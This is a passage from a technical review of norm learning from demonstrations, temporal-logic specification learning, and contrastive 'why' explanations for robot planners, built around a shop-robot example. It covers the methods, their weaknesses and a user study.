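| Gives up | (0.06, 0.94) | (0, 0.934) | 0.066, 0 | Not in every cell |

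In the first three cases the learner reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, even in a cell where it had never seen the demonstrator act. The weights it inferred were less accurate. The first demonstrator cared equally about the two norms, but the learner gave the good cell twice the weight of the bad one. In some other environment, the learner would spend three steps in a bad cell to gain two in a good one ($3 \times 0.332 < 2 \times 0.668$), a trade the demonstrator would not make.

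The last row is more worrying. This demonstrator wanted to be in the good cell but didn't think it worth the risk, and the learner concluded that the demonstrator wanted to avoid that cell. If someone removed the bad cell, the demonstrator would head for the good cell and the learner would stay away from it. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of $\beta$ caused the error, and report that a larger value gives better results but slower convergence. A larger $\beta$ may help, but ten short walks by an agent that has given up on a goal provide very little evidence that it ever had the goal.

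### What demonstrations cannot reveal

A shopper with 50 dollars who buys the trinket completes the errand and breaks no rule. This suggests that both weights are above zero, but doesn't show which is larger. Only demonstrations in which the errand and the rule conflict can show that, and even those usually narrow the ratio only to a range.

Strict priority can't be inferred from behaviour for the same reason. It produces different behaviour from a large finite weight only when lower-ranked gains add up to enough to outweigh that weight, and a demonstrator may never face such a case. The method also can't return a strict priority, because it outputs a list of weights.

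Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in all but the smallest environments, two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still rank other policies differently. Some researchers therefore have a weaker goal, as in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), which infers only a reward machine that is "policy-equivalent" to the true one. This is enough to copy behaviour in the same environment, but not to predict what the demonstrator would do in a new one, which is what Kasenberg and Scheutz want the weights for.

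Their method is also sensitive to the demonstrator's mistakes. The observed policy gives equal probability to every action the demonstrator has ever taken in a state, so a shopper who leaves honestly 99 times and steals once looks the same as one who steals half the time. The best-fitting weights for the errand and the rule are then equal. Using the actual frequencies would be an easy improvement.

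Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that more varied demonstrations give more accurate weights, and suggest that an agent could pose new moral dilemmas to a person. With only two specifications, this could be quick. Since $w_e/w_r$ is the largest acceptable risk of accidental theft per errand, the agent can ask "Would you send the robot if the risk were one in a thousand?" and use the answer to choose the next figure. If each answer halves the remaining range, ten answers shrink it by a factor of about a thousand. With many norms, though, the method takes exponential time, as does the planner it uses, and Kasenberg and Scheutz consider it impractical on real systems for now.

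### Learning the rules and the ranking as well

All this assumes that someone has already written the norms. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) learn a formula in LTLf from a teacher who only has to judge example trajectories. Their program lists every formula up to a given size that fits the judgements so far, picks two of them, and asks the teacher to judge a trajectory that satisfies only one of the two. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. When the teacher rejects the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver", the program can eliminate the weaker rule that a delivery must eventually follow every pick-up.

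The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared all the rivals. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more judgements if any sequence of events was allowed, and 2.5 if the environment ruled some out. Correct hints in ordinary language reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. The teacher was simulated, however. A person will sometimes misjudge a trajectory, and because the program keeps only formulas that fit every answer, a single wrong answer makes it discard the true one.

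A recorded trajectory may also contain errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, replace each recorded trajectory with the set of all trajectories that differ from it in at most $k$ entries, and look for a short formula that fits at least one member of each set. An honest shopping trip has four steps and five propositions, so $k = 1$ gives 21 candidates. This would let a learner keep the rule against shoplifting when a scanner misses one payment. But the learner would also accept a real theft as consistent with the rule, because a thief's trip differs from a permissible one only in whether *bought* is true at the last step.

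In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn the goals and their ranking together. The user compares pairs of trajectories and may answer that they are equally good or that they are not comparable. From these answers, the algorithm learns an automaton whose states carry ranks. Some pairs of ranks may be unordered, as in the gardener's preferences for the pollinating robot. The algorithm recovers the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons include a "characteristic sample", which contains enough pairs to tell its states and ranks apart. In general, deciding whether any automaton with at most $k$ states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete.

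A user may still prefer something dangerous. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) addresses this with a logic that scores each trajectory, positive if it satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The weights multiply parts of the score but are always positive, so they can't change its sign. Whatever the user prefers, a trajectory that violates the safety formula never scores higher than one that satisfies it.

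Karagulle and colleagues also give an example of a weight that no comparison can reveal. Suppose a signal must lie between 0 and 5 during at least one of steps 3, 4 and 5, and its values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2. The margins are −1, 1 and 2, and the score is the largest margin after weighting. The weight on step 3 cannot affect the score because the other two margins are positive. Karagulle and colleagues first remove all such weights, which makes the problem small enough for a solver to find the weights that agree with as many of the user's comparisons as possible.

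### How the planner answers "why"

People who ask why a robot did something usually have an alternative in mind. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, cites several studies in which people asked about plans in the form "Why did you do this instead of that?" A common way to answer is to make the robot plan again, this time requiring it to do "that", and compare the two plans. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) does this in classical planning by turning the question into a constraint. The 2020 algorithm of Kasenberg and colleagues does it for MDPs with LTL specifications, and the question can be any safe or co-safe formula $\psi$.

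To answer "why $\psi$?", the program first checks whether $\psi$ is true of what the robot did, and rejects the premise if it isn't. If $\psi$ is true, the program solves a planning problem whose only specification is ¬$\psi$. If even that plan fails to satisfy ¬$\psi$, then $\psi$ was unavoidable. Otherwise, the program adds ¬$\psi$ to the robot's specifications, ranks it above the rest, and plans again. The result is the trajectory that best satisfies the robot's original specifications among those on which $\psi$ is false.

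The example is the shop with glasses and a watch, where the robot can afford only one item and has bought the glasses. Each of these questions stops at a different point:

| Question | $\psi$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | ∀*x* G ¬*bought*(*x*) | False premise: it bought the glasses |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | ∃*x* G ¬*bought*(*x*) | Buying everything was impossible |
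| Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything? | ∃*x* G ¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*(*x*)) | Possible, but it would have broken more important rules |

(The paper prints ∀*x* in the last formula. That would ask why the robot left with nothing, and the program would have to reject the premise.)

In the third case, the user can ask how the robot would have done it. The robot answers that it would have picked up both items, bought the watch and left. If the user asks why that is worse, the robot answers that leaving with unpaid-for glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The plan it carried out brought home one item without stealing, whereas the alternative would have brought home two, one of them stolen. The rule against stealing has the higher rank, so the plan without theft is better.

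From this answer, the user can see which rule decided the choice, but not whether that rule has strict priority or only a larger weight. If the errand and the prohibition had the same rank and equal weights, the two plans would tie, since $1 - 0 = 2 - 1$. With even a slightly larger weight on the prohibition, the agent would give the same answer as under strict priority. To distinguish the two, the user has to ask about a case where one violation would allow many gains, such as entering the forbidden storeroom to collect a thousand parcels.

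The robot's answers are also useful when two options tie. Asked why it bought the glasses, the robot answers that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules. A user who wants the watch more then knows that the weights do not reflect this preference.

The answer about buying everything is less helpful. The robot doesn't mention that it lacked the money, because the program doesn't look for what in the environment makes something impossible.

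### Minimal evidence

The program can also back up its claim that a trajectory fails a specification. It looks for the smallest set of facts, each a proposition or its negation at a particular step, that proves the failure whatever else was true. Take the robot with 20 dollars that left with nothing, and the alternative in which it steals the trinket:

- The actual trip fails the errand. The evidence is that *holding* was false at steps 0 and 1, which is the whole trip.
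- The alternative breaks the prohibition. The evidence is that at step 2 *leftStore* and *holding* are true and *bought* is false.

There may be several smallest sets. On the honest trip with 50 dollars, the robot never satisfies F (*leftStore* ∧ *onShelf*). Proving this takes one fact for each of the four steps. At step 0 the fact must be that the robot is still inside, and at step 3 it must be that the trinket is off the shelf. Either fact works at steps 1 and 2, so there are four equally small sets.

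Three facts prove a theft however long the trip is, but proving that an errand failed takes at least one fact for every step, which is hardly an explanation for a trip of a hundred steps. The definition also assumes a listener who understands the formula perfectly but hasn't seen the trajectory, whereas most shop owners have seen the trajectory but don't understand the formula. The dialogue system stores the evidence but does not use it in its replies. The evidence also covers only the violations, so the user still has to trust that the planner had no better alternative.

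### The user study

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the dialogues in 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They recruited 90 participants but lost one to a technical failure. The remaining 89 each read five dialogues in one of three versions. The first used the full system, the second had the same content but translated the formulas literally, and the third gave only short handwritten replies, such as that the alternative was impossible. On five-point scales, participants rated how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate (intelligibility) and how it makes decisions (mental model), and how much they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

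| Rating | Effect of version, F(2, 86) | Share of variance explained | Full system against literal wording | Full system against short replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 14.26, p < .001 | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Mental model | 16.82, p < .001 | 28% | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | 5.70, p = .005 | 12% | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The full system had higher ratings in every comparison, but the last difference was not significant at the usual .05 level. The 2019 paper's discussion still claims that people trusted the full system more than both of the other versions. The 2020 paper corrects this to only one of them. It adds that the study does not support the explanation algorithm itself, since all three versions used the same algorithm and differed mainly in how they expressed its output. The robot in the dialogues always behaved well, so it is still untested whether the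 explanations would lower people's trust in a robot with bad priorities, the case where a designer most needs them.

### Changing the rules by talking

In the system that Kasenberg and colleagues describe, a user who dislikes the robot's answer can change its norms in the same conversation. The user adds a norm with "you must" or "you must not" and removes one with "you don't have to" or "you may". "Suppose" makes the robot work out what it would do under the changed norms, and "make it so" adopts the change. It is sensible to try a change with "suppose" first, because the effects of a new norm are easy to misjudge.

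One reason is that every new norm outranks all the old ones. If the owner of the robot with 20 dollars tells it "you must leave the store while holding the trinket", this norm outranks the one against stealing, and the robot will steal the trinket. Kasenberg and colleagues worry about malicious users and suggest that only trusted people should be able to remove norms, or that some moral norms should be permanent. Neither would prevent this theft, since the owner removes nothing. They also suggest a better safeguard, in which the robot shows what it would do with the new norm at different ranks and asks which the user wants.

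### When the robot is wrong or unlucky

The algorithm assumes that the robot knows how its environment works, knows what it did, and has acted optimally, so it never considers that the alternative might have been better. A robot whose scanner misreports *bought* would sincerely deny having stolen anything. The running time is exponential in the number of specifications, among other things. A conference poster by Kasenberg and colleagues describes the planner as impractical for nontrivial domains.

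The algorithm also requires a deterministic environment, because it compares one trajectory with another. The planner can handle chance, so a natural extension would compare policies instead. When the card reader sometimes blocks the robot's card permanently, an honest robot comes home without the trinket on one trip in eight, and its owner asks why. Planning again with "leave while holding the trinket" at the top rank produces a robot that tries to pay and steals only if its card is blocked, so it always gets the trinket but steals on one trip in eight. The honest robot could then answer that it had bad luck, and that only a willingness to steal would have guaranteed success.

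Other researchers have compared policies in roughly this way, though for different planners. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024), a searcher looks for a hidden target worth 500 and can also visit a known location worth 3. Once the target's position is known, the user asks why the searcher didn't visit the known location on the way. The user's route would have found the target and earned more on that occasion, so a comparison of the two trajectories would favour it. But the route ignores that the target's position was unknown at the start. The paper therefore compares the two policies by their "feature expectations", which reflect how much of each objective a policy achieves on average. For the target, the figure is 0.296 for the user's route and 0.731 for the searcher's policy.

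*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) generates contrastive explanations for the policies of several agents acting together. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) explains the decisions of a planner that assigns passengers to vehicles by searching a tree of possible futures. It translates users' questions into a branching-time logic, whose formulas can refer to all future paths at once, and checks them on the tree. The planner explores little of the options that look poor early on, so the tree may contain too little information to answer reliably why a passenger did not get a closer vehicle. The system therefore lets users ask about actions that the planner neither recommended nor explored enough.
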